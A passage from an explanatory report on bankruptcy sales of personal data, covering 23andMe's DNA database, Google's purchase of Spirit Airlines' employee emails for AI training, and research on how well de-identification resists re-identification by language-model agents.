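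Forty-two governments had claimed at least $100 billion over the breach. In July 2026 the Plan Administration Trust (2026), which is winding up the old company under the name Chrome Holding, asked the court to approve a settlement of $18 million. The settlement would bar Chrome from selling to consumers or collecting personal data for five years, but those limits would not apply to the nonprofit that now has the DNA.

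California did not join the settlement. It had sued Chrome in May, but Walsh ruled on 10 July that the state could not seek money in that lawsuit. California's separate claim in the bankruptcy was still on the court's calendar in late August (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, 2026).

### The new owner

TTAM, now called 23andMe Research Institute, has appointed the advisory board it promised. The institute says the board will advise on protecting members' information and on the privacy effects of new technology. Because the board only advises, it cannot veto a use of the data as an independent regulator might.

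In May 2026 the nonprofit announced a partnership that lets members connect their medical records to their genetic profiles (23andMe Research Institute, *23andMe Partners with HealthEx to Connect Medical Records with Your DNA*, 2026). An AI feature, then still in testing, combines the two with laboratory results and lifestyle data to make health recommendations. Members choose whether to connect their records, so this is quite different from selling the database to an AI developer. But the linked data would reveal more about a person than the DNA alone and would be more valuable in any later sale.

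Wojcicki wants 23andMe to have data from many more people. It had about 13 million users when she said, in Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Is Back as Nonprofit Aiming to Reach 100 Million Users* (2026), that "particularly in an AI world, you want hundreds of millions." When Walsh approved the sale, he recognised that TTAM might later take the business in a direction its customers did not expect, and he relied on state laws and future lawsuits to limit that risk.

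### How often ombudsmen object

Richards asked for more than ombudsmen usually do. Bradley's *Privacy for Sale* collects ombudsmen's reports from past bankruptcies in which companies offered to sell the private information of hundreds of millions of consumers. He considers the reports a neglected body of privacy law because they apply general rules to particular sales, while most disputes over privacy policies settle before a court interprets anything.

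Bradley's companion study, *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts*, examines how well the system protects people. Nearly every report showed the ombudsman "tinkering with aspects of proposed sales while ultimately letting them proceed". Bradley concludes that the system mainly reassures the public that somebody is protecting their data. Citing his work, Gotberg testified that in most cases the ombudsman recommends approval, even when the sale violates the privacy policy.

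The studies and the 23andMe case together suggest that an ombudsman will rarely stop a sale but can improve one. RadioShack's buyer got far less data than the company had, and a seller who expects a review may drop its worst terms in advance. Walsh also noted that TTAM's commitments had already dealt with some of Richards's recommendations.

### Whether to change the rules

The creditors' committee supported the 23andMe sale because the $305 million price was nearly six times the opening bid. Researchers also had a reason to support it, because more than 80% of customers had agreed to take part in medical research and selling the whole business kept their data together. If 23andMe had needed new consent, it would have lost everyone who did not answer, and those people may differ from the rest in age or health. Richards accepted that the research was valuable, but concluded that without consent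 the likely harms of the sale outweighed its benefits.

Critics reply that people who agree to research by one organisation have not thereby accepted whichever organisation buys it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argues that under California's law a company must renew consent as its business and purposes change, so an old business-transfer clause is irrelevant. This argument reasonably explains why a legislature would require separate consent, but it is less convincing as a reading of a law that does not mention new owners.

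Gotberg opposes special restrictions on bankruptcy sales. She argues that if Congress banned these sales, failing companies would sell the data before filing, with no judge or public notice and probably at a lower price. Loeb & Loeb similarly observes that 23andMe could have avoided the proceeding by selling itself a year earlier. Gotberg would instead apply one rule to every sale of personal data, give consumers a few standard privacy policies to choose from, and set fixed damages for violations. A judge could then compare the cost of breaking a promise with the money a sale would raise.

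Two Senate bills from 2025 address genetic data, but neither was law when Walsh approved the sale. The Don't Sell My DNA Act would add genetic information to the Bankruptcy Code's definition of personal data and require customers' affirmative consent before a bankrupt company could sell it. The Genomic Data Protection Act would give customers of genetic-testing companies a right to delete their data and have their samples destroyed, whether or not the company was bankrupt.

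The second bill is closer to what Gotberg recommends, but it relies on customers to act. The first bill would protect people who do nothing, as Richards wanted. But to work in a case like 23andMe's, a consent rule would also have to cover reorganisation plans. Otherwise a company could avoid the rule with something like the Plan Toggle, which changes the owner without moving the data.

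## Work emails sold to AI companies: Spirit Airlines and failed startups

When 23andMe sold its DNA database, an ombudsman and five states argued for its customers. The ombudsman's role and most American privacy laws concern consumers, so nobody had the job of arguing for Spirit Airlines' former staff. Their unions argued for them and got Google to accept tighter terms than those in the original sale agreement.

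### Why developers want records of real work

AI agents need practice to learn office work, but few companies would let them practise on live systems, so developers use simulated workplaces, called gyms. One method starts with a copy of a real company's mailboxes, chats and support tickets as they stood at some past moment. The developer picks a task that staff later finished, hides everything they wrote after that moment, and gives the task to the agent, which can attempt it thousands of times. A program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make the actions that led to high scores more likely.

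An airline's archive is well suited to developing AI agents. If a storm closes an airport for an afternoon, the airline's records may include the messages in which staff discussed the problem, the crews they reassigned and the passengers they rebooked. A developer could ask an agent to plan the recovery, then compare its plan with what the staff did. This works much better if the developer can tell, even with names removed, that the dispatcher in the chat is the person who reassigned the crew. The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* attributes the archive's value to these links, which text scraped from the web lacks.

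Google has said only that the data can help improve its products and AI models. The Next Web reports two other deals that suggest possible uses. Google's cloud division signed a five-year partnership with the airline Ryanair on 12 August 2026, covering fleet operations and maintenance scheduling. Google was also in talks to pay $1.5 billion for a start-up with 35 staff that builds simulated environments for coding. According to the same article, Meta had tried to collect similar records from its current employees and paused the programme after they revolted.

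### The auction

Google signed a confidentiality agreement with Spirit on 18 June 2026, four days before the bankruptcy court approved the bidding rules, according to PPC Land (2026), which covers the advertising business. Spirit held the auction online on 14 August. Google opened at $5 million, and Mercor, the data supplier that had approached Warmly, bid $5.2 million. Mercor then offered $7 million if it could take the raw data and de-identify it itself. Google won with $10 million, and Mercor became the backup buyer at $7.5 million.

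The Next Web takes Mercor's $7 million offer as a sign that the company valued the raw data more than a cleaned version. The bids are weak evidence for this, because prices rose throughout the auction and Mercor's final bid, for the de-identified data, was higher than $7 million.

PPC Land describes the schedule of assets attached to the sale agreement. It included:

- about 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts, going back to 2018, and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages
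- records of 175,658 employees, going back to 1986, with payroll records, tax forms and time cards
- 516 collections of source code, with about 30 million lines, and 667,563 IT support tickets
- board presentations, merger papers, litigation files and successive drafts of contracts
- records of flights, crews, maintenance, fuel and fares.

About 17,000 people lost their jobs when Spirit stopped flying, so roughly nine in ten of the employees in those records must have left earlier. A baggage handler who had left twenty years before had little reason to follow the airline's bankruptcy.

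Spirit filed the notice naming Google at 10 p.m. on a Friday, and objections were due by 4 p.m. the following Monday, so even someone following the case had little time to object.

### What Google first agreed to

Axios reported that Spirit's investment banker told the court the data contained no personally identifiable information, yet the schedule listed tax forms. The banker's statement makes sense only if it describes the data after de-identification, so the workers' privacy depended on how well the data was de-identified.

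Under the August agreement, it would have gone as follows:

1. Spirit gives the files to a contractor that Google has chosen or accepted.
2. The contractor removes or alters details that could tie a record to a particular consumer. It must do so "while preserving referential integrity", which means keeping the links between records, so that one renamed person stays the same person across files.
3. Google pays the contractor, on top of the $10 million, and may comment on the process.
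4. The contractor certifies, to Google's reasonable satisfaction, that the result meets California's legal standard for de-identified data and, for health information, the federal medical-privacy standard.
5. Google receives the files and promises not to intentionally connect them with any person or household.

The Next Web fairly describes these terms as standard commercial drafting and notes that they fall short of an independent audit. Google would want the contractor to satisfy the law but also to leave as much useful detail as possible in the data. The agreement did give some protection by applying both legal standards even if they would not otherwise have covered the data.

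Google could also pass the data on if each recipient accepted the same promise. PPC Land found no limit on how many times the data could be transferred and no duty to disclose who received it. A flight attendant might therefore never learn which companies had her messages.

Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer who chairs the board of an advertising-industry group, pointed out on LinkedIn that Google was telling competition authorities something quite different, "effectively stating that it's all but impossible to truly anonymize data." An American judge and the European Commission had ordered Google to share search data with rivals. The Commission found that Google's first offer had removed between 90% and 100% of unique search queries. Google could consistently defend both positions, because search queries and airline records pose different problems, but it argued for removing a great deal from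 data its rivals would receive and for keeping the links in data it would receive itself.

### Which passenger data is included

News reports disagree about whether the sale included passenger data. Broderick (2026), in *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training*, reported that the deal includes "booking and frequent flyer information". EconoTimes (2026), in *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data*, cited the ombudsman in reporting that the sale excluded passenger databases.

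The August schedule explains much of this conflict. It excluded 97.5 million customer profiles, the 50.2 million loyalty programme members, and customer call recordings and chats. But it included payments, refunds, vouchers and about 190 million passenger name records, the files an airline creates for bookings. These files normally contain a traveller's name and itinerary, which the contractor would have had to remove or alter.

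The revised agreement of 9 November excludes Spirit's customer list and personal data, according to Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*. *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (Vasile, 2026) reports that Google will still get revenue data. Google will probably receive some records of what people booked and paid, but not their identities or loyalty accounts. Broderick's mention of frequent flyers is hard to reconcile with either version of the agreement.

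Passengers also appear in staff emails, for instance when an employee describes a complaint. Excluding the customer database does not remove those emails, so passengers too depend on the contractor.

The August agreement also left Spirit free to sell its customer list, including each traveller's yearly spending, to hospitality or travel companies. Passengers' data could therefore be excluded from Google's purchase and still be sold to a hotel chain.

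### The objections

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA told the court that the deal's privacy protections were designed for consumers, although its contents were "disproportionately employee-facing". The union asked the court to exclude all flight attendants' data, according to AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google*. *‘Adding insult to injury’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the union did not try to undo the auction or stop the estate from making money from data.

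The union described its interest as confidentiality, which is broader than anonymity. If a file describes how the union and Spirit settled a grievance, a contractor can de-identify it by replacing the attendant's name with a code, but the file still shows what the union was willing to accept. A reader at another airline might find that useful.

Judge Sean Lane postponed the hearing from 19 August to 9 September because of the objection, and it was delayed further as the parties negotiated. Other labour groups also objected. Patterson Belknap's *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies* reports another objection from someone who argued that the sale wrongly included their intellectual property. A large company's archive contains a lot of other people's confidential material, and those draft contracts must include terms proposed by the other businesses involved.

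The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, and the law professor Seema Patel filed a brief supporting the flight attendants. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, lawyers at EPIC, were concerned that tax records could help identity thieves and that messages could reveal someone's religion or disability. Messages could also show that workers had organised against management, which might hurt their chances of getting another job. The two lawyers were also concerned that an AI system could infer things about people by combining the archive with public information.

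They also warn that the sale would encourage employers to collect as much data about staff as possible, in case they could sell it in bankruptcy. Few managers collect data to prepare for bankruptcy, so the warning seems more relevant to healthy companies, which can now sell such data too.

In October, 121 members of Congress, led by Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Steven Horsford, wrote to urge Spirit and Google to exclude employee information as far as possible. Google replied that it was "not looking to buy any personal information" (Shepardson, 2026, *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale*).

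In a report to the court the same month, the consumer privacy ombudsman found that Spirit and Google had taken "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*, and recommended approval. EconoTimes reported that her review did not assess the risks to employees or third parties. The court therefore had no independent opinion on the risks to the people who wrote the emails, only on those to passengers, most of whose data was staying out of the sale.

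### What the unions won

By mid-October, Spirit had agreed to leave out medical and disability records and drug and alcohol test results. These were probably the easiest exclusions to win, because federal disability law already requires employers to keep medical information confidential, and transport rules generally forbid airlines to give outsiders a worker's test results without the worker's written consent. The unions then secured further exclusions and a check on the contractor's work.

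| | August agreement | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel records | Included after de-identification | Medical, drug-test, disciplinary, performance, payroll and grievance records excluded, along with identity documents |
| Emails and Teams messages | Included after de-identification | Most still included, after stricter de-identification |
| Check on the contractor | Google can comment, and the certificate must satisfy Google | An independent reviewer, chosen in consultation with the unions, examines the contractor's risk assessment before it can certify the data |
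| Links between records | Kept | Kept where the records remain |
| Google's promise | Not to intentionally connect the data with a person or household | Not to knowingly identify people, try to do so, or profile employees |
| Handling | Google may pass the data on if recipients make the same promise | Google must keep the data confidential and process it in a secure environment |

The independent review may be the biggest improvement, because it covers employees as well as passengers and happens before Google receives anything. The August terms had left that judgement to a contractor that was paid by Google and had to satisfy it.

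The messages are still most of what Google wanted. Personnel files are easy to exclude because they are kept in a known system. But a flight attendant's email to a supervisor about surgery is in an ordinary mailbox, among 100 million other messages, and a person or program has to find it before it can be excluded. Staff also refer to colleagues by nickname, or by descriptions such as "the captain who missed the Orlando flight", which may identify the person to everyone who worked there.

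The duty of confidentiality probably makes it harder for Google to pass the archive on. Arjun Bhatnagar, chief executive of the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that Google's promise "is supposed to follow the data", but that whenever someone copies, licenses or steals a dataset like this, somebody finds a way to connect the details.

### The withdrawal and the approval

The Association of Flight Attendants-CWA withdrew its objections on the night of 9 November, according to its *AFA Wins Data Privacy Protections for Former Spirit Flight Attendants* (2026). Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* reports that other unions withdrew theirs too. Airways Magazine describes a formal notice dated 17 November, in which the flight attendants' union made its withdrawal conditional on a court order that substantially matched the revised terms, so that neither company could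 quietly weaken them at the last stage.

Lane approved the sale from the bench that day. As of 18 November, the written order had not appeared and nobody had confirmed that Google had received the data, according to EconoTimes.

Law360's *Union In Uncharted Territory With Spirit Data Deal Objection* had reported in October that experts considered the legal questions novel. Because the unions settled, Lane approved terms they had already accepted without having to decide whether workers could have blocked the sale of their messages. The next union to object can cite Spirit's terms to show what a buyer will accept, but it will have to make the legal argument from the beginning.

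### Why consumer rules leave employees out

Like the bankruptcy rules on selling personal data, most general state privacy laws protect people as consumers, not as workers. Virginia's law, passed in 2021, covers residents acting as individuals or members of a household and excludes anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context".

There are practical reasons for this. An employer has to keep payroll and discipline records even if the worker objects, so a right to delete them would be hard to apply. Legislators could also assume that labour law covered the workplace. But American labour law mostly governs pay, safety, discrimination and organising, and it developed long before outsiders would pay millions for a company's internal chats.

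Spirit's agreement with Google had the same gap. Its definition of the assets excluded anything that could reasonably be associated with "a consumer", plus anything else that counts as personal data under "applicable data protection laws". The second exclusion adds little protection for staff where the applicable law leaves them out.

California is the main exception, because its privacy law has fully covered employees since 2023 and defines "consumer" as any resident of the state. A flight attendant living in Los Angeles could therefore argue that even the August wording protected her, while a crewmate living in Florida would have had a much weaker argument.

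Employees also have fewer privacy promises to rely on than OkCupid's users, who could point to a privacy policy that the company had broken. American employers commonly tell staff that work accounts belong to the company and that managers may read them. Employees who accept these terms on their first day do not learn from them that an AI company may buy their messages.

### Who can enforce Google's promises

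Only Spirit and Google were parties to the August agreement. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji point out that neither the union nor the workers could have enforced Google's promise under contract law, and they compare it to a "pinky promise". Voice actors face the same privity problem when a speech company resells their recordings, but Spirit's workers have the added difficulty that the company that could have sued Google is winding up. It has little reason to sue the buyer of its data, and soon it won't exist.

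The November terms are stronger mainly because the union tied them to a court order. A bankruptcy court can enforce its own orders, and the union could ask it to do so if Google broke this one. A former employee acting alone could also ask, but would have to find a lawyer and explain why the order protects them.

Under the August agreement, Google publicly committed to keep the data de-identified, and the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, as it did with OkCupid. The FTC has also acted over workers' data before, for example in 2011, when it settled with the payroll company Ceridian after hackers obtained records of employees of Ceridian's customers.

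Both routes depend on someone discovering the breach. If a Google engineer worked out who had written a message, the writer would have no way of knowing. So it matters how long the independent oversight lasts, because a review before delivery can catch a badly cleaned file, but only continuing supervision could catch a later attempt to identify someone. Vasile, following The Wall Street Journal, describes a monitor who will oversee Google's handling of the data, while Airways Magazine describes a reviewer who checks the contractor's assessment before certification.

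### Bargaining over data

The Association of Flight Attendants could still object after Spirit's employees had lost their jobs. It also represents crews at other airlines, so it still had staff, lawyers and money. The Next Web was therefore wrong about Spirit when it wrote in August, about the attraction of a defunct company's records, that "an estate has nobody left to object".

Sara Nelson, the union's president, said that "without our union, there would have been no one to speak for workers". This is a slight exaggeration, because EPIC also filed a brief, though in support of an objection the union had already made. Spirit's office staff also benefited, because Google agreed to exclude their payroll records as well as the flight attendants'. The November terms also protect material that is confidential under a collective bargaining agreement, which helps only workers covered by one.

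Nelson wants to put similar protections into the union's contracts with other airlines. A clause could, for instance, forbid an airline from selling crew members' messages without the union's agreement, and require any buyer to accept the same limit. Such a clause would be harder to escape in bankruptcy than a promise in a privacy policy, because a company in Chapter 11 has to negotiate with the union and then persuade a judge before it can reject a collective agreement.

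A union that asks for the clause on control over data may have to give up something else in the same negotiations. About nine in ten American employees do not belong to a union. They could ask for the clause individually, but a new recruit is unlikely to get it.

### Archives sold without a court

Start-ups rarely have unions, and most sales of their archives happen without a judge's review. When the captioning company cielo24 sold its old messages through SimpleClosure, it did not have to publish a schedule of assets or wait for objections. Outside California, few American laws require a closing company to tell its former staff about such a sale. The people who wrote the messages may find out only if the founder tells them or talks to a journalist.

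Known prices are mostly offers, and those reported for working companies went no higher than $1.8 million. Spirit's $10 million is much higher, but Spirit had far more data and an auction, in which competition with Mercor doubled Google's opening bid. A founder with an offer from only one broker has no rival bid to compare it with, but also no court deadline, so may get a lower or higher price than a bankrupt seller with the same records.

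Trent Krupp guessed on X that the Spirit data was worth three to five times what Google paid, because Mercor could have sold it to several AI laboratories. Mercor stopped bidding at $7.5 million, which does not support his estimate, but his reasoning explains why a broker might pay for records it has no use for itself.

Private sales also lack the pressure that improved the terms in Spirit's case. Mercor offered to take Spirit's raw data and clean it afterwards, and in a private deal the seller can accept such an offer without hearing from an ombudsman or a union. Staff at a ten-person company may be particularly exposed, because anyone who worked there can tell which renamed person was the only engineer.

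Employees of a company that is still operating can complain to their employer, and Meta's experience suggests that it may listen. But they first have to know that the company plans to license their chats, and it has some reason not to tell them. Staff who know that an AI developer will read their messages may write less candidly, which would make the archive less valuable.

### The case for selling

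A closing company usually owes money, and selling its archive can help pay final wages, refunds or suppliers' bills. Spirit said it was trying "to maximize value for its creditors", as its legal duties required.

Spirit's workers were among those creditors. In August Nelson told Hong that flight attendants were still owed accrued vacation and sick leave. American bankruptcy law ranks many unpaid wages, up to a cap, ahead of ordinary debts, but lenders with a claim on particular assets are generally paid first. If the whole $10 million had gone to the 17,000 people who lost their jobs, each would have received about $590. That would have helped someone out of work, but it would have covered little of what a long-serving employee might be owed.

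The sale also suggests that protecting workers need not cost creditors much. Google's price stayed at $10 million after the unions removed payroll, performance and medical records from the lot. Those files evidently mattered far less to Google than to the people in them, and Spirit could have left them out in August. The negotiations, though, delayed the payment by about three months and must have added to the estate's legal fees.

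The messages are a harder case, since excluding them would have removed most of what Google was paying for. Patterson Belknap also objects that selling companies' private records could speed up the automation of office work. De-identification does not prevent this, because an agent trained on Spirit's archive could learn how a scheduler reassigns crews without learning the scheduler's name, and another airline could then use the agent instead of hiring a scheduler.

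## What removing names from a dataset achieves

A company that de-identifies its data can often sell it without asking for new consent, because most privacy laws cover only information about identifiable people. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists the European Union, California, Brazil and Singapore among the places with such laws, although European law is stricter about data that has codes in place of names. Companies have long treated data without names as safer to share and sell, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Identification Means Anonymization Isn’t a Safe Legal Harbor* (2026), but AI is making that assumption harder to defend.

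### From a name to a code

Suppose an airline's archive contains this invented message: "Dana Ruiz, 312-555-0148, is off from 14 March for her knee operation. Can Luis cover the Detroit desk?" A contractor would usually de-identify it in four steps:

1. Find the details. Software looks for patterns, such as the ten digits of a phone number. It also uses named-entity recognition, in which a model labels words as people, places or organisations.
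2. Delete or mask what nobody needs, such as the phone number.
3. Generalise the rest, so that "14 March" becomes "March" and "Detroit" becomes "Midwest".
4. Give each person a stable code. Ruiz becomes E-4471 wherever she appears, and Luis becomes E-2093.

In the edited message, the sender says that E-4471 is off in March for her knee operation and asks whether E-2093 can cover the Midwest desk. The operation is still mentioned because it is neither a name nor a number.

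Names and phone numbers are direct identifiers, each of which points to one person by itself. A job title or a birth date is an indirect identifier, which fits many people, but several indirect identifiers together may fit only one person.

### One employee in three files

An AI developer who wants to learn how the airline handled a storm needs exact dates and airports, so the contractor may skip the third step and leave them unchanged. Suppose the identifier E-4471 then appears in a mailbox, a roster and a pay file. Suppose also that an outsider curious about Ruiz has read her public work profile and her post about her first day of leave.

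| What the outsider looks for in the roster | Employees who match |
|---|---|
| Any employee | 9,000 |
| Crew-scheduling supervisors | 60 |
| Those based in Detroit | 7 |
| Those whose leave began on 14 March | 1 |

The outsider learns little new from the roster. But the same code can be used to find Ruiz's salary and a court-ordered deduction for a debt in the pay file, along with six years of her email. Because referential integrity keeps each person's code the same across files, matching someone in the least sensitive file identifies their records in all the others.

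The contractor could prevent this by giving Ruiz a different code in each file. The outsider would still find her in the roster but could not easily find her in the other files. However, the developer could no longer tell that the person who raised the alarm in an email was the one who changed the roster. As a compromise, the contractor could keep each code for a single incident and then replace it. The storm would still work as a training task, but a project that took Ruiz a year would not. Even then, someone could sometimes rejoin the files by comparing times, for example if only one supervisor was working on a particular night.

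Spirit's agreement asked the contractor to hide identities while keeping the links in the data. Experts interviewed in Law360's *Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns* questioned how useful the data would be if too much identifying information were removed.

In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by 650,000 users. It had replaced each name with a code, but each user's searches were still linked, and journalists soon identified a woman from her search history. In 2026, when the European Commission ordered Google to share search data with rivals, it required each user's search history to be split into short pieces. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) describes these "mini-sessions", which contain at most three records each. Every combination of day, language,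 location and device must also cover at least 1,000 signed-in users.

### Two formal measures of privacy

That minimum of 1,000 resembles an older idea called k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if each record matches at least k − 1 others on the traits an outsider might know. Ruiz's roster entry has a k of 1. If the roster gave only the region and the quarter, perhaps twelve supervisors would match and her k would be 12. The k in Britain's standard for health data is 5.

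This works for a table with a few columns, because someone can list the traits an outsider might know. Nobody can make that list for a mailbox, where the traits might include a knee operation, a dog's name or a favourite joke. Almost every mailbox is unique, so the contractor would have to delete nearly everything in five of them to make them match.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. For any result, it requires that

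probability with her data ≤ e^ε × probability without her data

and the same with the two probabilities swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At an ε of 0.1, including Ruiz can change the probability of any result by at most about 11%. At an ε of 10, it can change it by a factor of about 22,000, which is a very weak promise. An airline could publish the number of staff on leave in March with a little random noise added, and the figure would still be useful.

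An email is harder to protect because the words themselves are the result, so adding noise means changing the words, and strong noise leaves nonsense. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, measured this on 53 real interviews about people's work. They chose these interviews because an AI agent with web search had already linked each one to a person or a small group. They treated the interviews in different ways, had three AI models try to identify the speakers again, and checked how much of the content remained.

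| Treatment | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, Microsoft's free tool for masking names and numbers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method, which finds and rewrites revealing phrases | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 per word or word fragment | 4–10 | 59.3% |
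| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 per word or word fragment | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA offers the best compromise here, but it has no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and a stronger attacker might defeat it. It also loses about a quarter of the content, and a buyer would have to judge whether the lost content was what made the dataset worth buying.

A developer can instead apply differential privacy during training, by limiting how much each example can change the model's parameters and adding noise at every step. This suits text better because the noise isn't added to the text itself. But Krčo and colleagues note that it often makes the model much less useful. The guarantee also commonly covers one example at a time, whereas Ruiz appears in thousands of emails, many written by other people.

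### Early re-identification experiments

Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that 87% of Americans had a unique combination of ZIP code, birth date and gender. In 2013, de Montjoye and colleagues found that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of people in a set of mobile-phone records. An airline roster also records places and times. Crew members share each flight with colleagues, but their combinations of flights soon differ.

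Even when a record is unique, an attacker needs an outside source that attaches a name to the same details. Narayanan and Shmatikov found one in the 2000s, when they matched supposedly anonymous Netflix film ratings to public reviews on IMDb. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that such attacks needed either structured data or many hours of skilled work, so people who wrote under a pseudonym were fairly safe.

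### What language models changed

Lermen and colleagues tested whether a language model could identify people from their posts after names were removed. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess about the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

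In a second experiment, the researchers started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000. When they accepted guesses only above a confidence level at which 99% were right, they found 45.1% of the accounts, while a version of the Netflix method found 0.1%. They acknowledge that people who link their accounts openly are probably easier to find than those who want to hide.

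Experiments on data that a company had redacted give lower figures. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to published works, using ordinary tools and a few written instructions. Lermen and colleagues judged that they had identified nine of 33. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried all 1,250 and found 43 matches, or 3.4%. Scientists are easy to identify because they describe projects that they have also published under their names. The researchers had no list of participants' names to check against, so some of the matches may be wrong.

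Wen and Li generated 822 interviews from public facts about real people who had answered questions under their own names on Reddit, so they could check whether AI models identified the right person. The best models identified the person in about 48% of the interviews. The researchers then picked 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the person, and used the software tool Presidio to mask names and places. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of these. Presidio had changed only 0.42% of the characters in the text, and the clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's role on a project.

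Adding false details worked better, cutting the average success rate from 75% to 34%. Some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. False details would also spoil an archive for a developer who wanted an accurate record of events.

These people all had a public presence online, so the results don't show how often baggage handlers could be identified. Still, a mailbox contains far more clues than one interview, and former colleagues can supply the missing facts.

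### How many details the tools miss

Krčo and colleagues tested 12 tools for removing personal details on invented medical conversations, chatbot sessions and meetings. An AI model then tried to recover enough details to narrow each text to fewer than five people in the United States. After Presidio had processed the texts, the model succeeded with 41% of those that gave details in a standard form and 77% of those that gave them in an unusual form, such as a phone number written partly in words. For Microsoft's Azure service, the figures were 22% and 33%, partly because Azure also deleted a lot of harmless text. The model had more difficulty with texts that only hinted at someone's traits. It succeeded with 32% of these before processing, and the best tool reduced this only to 19%.

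Results vary a great deal with the kind of document:

- In messages between mathematics tutors and pupils, Presidio found 75–78% of the personal details, but only about a quarter of what it flagged was personal, according to *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026). It mistook mathematics for identifying numbers, and might do the same with flight numbers.
- In *REDACT* (2026), a test in several languages, Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details. The language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 74% and 77%.
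- In scanned documents, Presidio caught 97% of those with a US social security number, Google's tool 93%, Amazon's 77% and Azure 70%, according to *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026). None of the four could detect seven of the eleven sensitive types of detail that the researchers recorded.

Azure was therefore the safest tool in one test and the worst in another, so a seller can't rely on a published score and has to check a sample of its own archive by hand. Newer language models will probably find more identifying details than these tools did, but attackers can use them too.

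Small error rates also matter at this scale. If one in a thousand of Spirit's 100 million emails mentioned a colleague's illness, a tool that caught 97% of them would miss 3,000.

### When a model repeats its training text

Someone who has the trained model but not the dataset may still learn private facts, because models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them. If a model processes the same unusual sentence many times during training, its parameters may encode the whole sentence, and a user who types the first half can get the model to produce the rest.

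Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that they could extract hundreds of passages of training text from the language model GPT-2, some containing names, phone numbers and email addresses. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) estimates that the Pile, a widely used public training set, contains about 12.6 million email addresses.

Removing duplicates reduces how much a model memorises, which matters for company email because each reply may quote earlier messages. But Krčo and colleagues report that models can still memorise passages that appear in many slightly different versions. They also report that nobody can currently guarantee that a model will not repeat a sensitive passage.

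Masking works better at keeping a model from repeating personal details than at stopping a determined investigator. A model cannot repeat Ruiz's phone number if the contractor removed it from every file. But the tools' mistakes affect the model too. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found that the masking tool Presidio left some personal details in medical and legal training data and removed harmless text that could have made the model more useful.

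What a model memorises in training can also help to identify people in other datasets. Three of the models that Wen and Li tested named 15–28% of the interviewees this way, without searching the web.

### Harm to a group when nobody is identified

Suppose the airline's files show that all twelve mechanics at a small base have asked for advances on their wages. An outsider cannot tell which record belongs to which mechanic, so k is 12, but still learns that all of them are short of money. According to CWA District 2-13, the flight attendants' union raised a similar concern about Spirit's linked records, warning that a reader could reconstruct facts about "small identifiable groups".

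The affected group can be much larger. A model trained on the archive might learn that crews usually accept an unpopular shift if a manager asks a second time. If another airline built this into its scheduling software, its crews would be worse off even though the archive held none of their data. Differential privacy does not prevent this. It allows a study to conclude that smoking causes cancer, even if an insurer then charges every smoker more, because the conclusion would be the same without any one smoker's data.

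A promise not to identify anyone does not cover this harm either, and regulators may overlook it. d'Entremont and colleagues note that European guidance on anonymity includes checking whether someone could infer facts about a person, but the Commission's tests for Google's search data do not explicitly include this check.

### The case that few buyers would try

Defenders of data sales reply that most of these experiments measure what happens when somebody tries, and that few buyers will. The usual way to express this is

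risk = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

If an attack would identify 5% of people, but contracts and audits reduce the chance of an attack to one in ten, each person's risk of being identified is 0.5%. An AI developer wants to know how schedulers work, so it gains little from learning that E-4471 is Dana Ruiz, and trying to find out could lead to a lawsuit.

The best evidence for this position comes from a study by d'Entremont and colleagues, funded by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Six researchers spent three weeks trying to find 98,501 named people in Google's search data. They collected public facts about each person, such as a conference they were due to attend, and used an AI model to look for matching searches. Google checked their 1,972 guesses and confirmed 93. That is 0.094% of the people targeted, below the acceptable limit of 0.47% that the researchers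 had set after allowing for contracts and other safeguards.

Google had argued that such data was almost impossible to anonymise, so this finding does not obviously favour the funder. The finding is somewhat uncertain because Google could not determine whether 761 of the guesses were right. If all of them were, the rate would be 0.867%, above the limit, but the researchers consider that unlikely.

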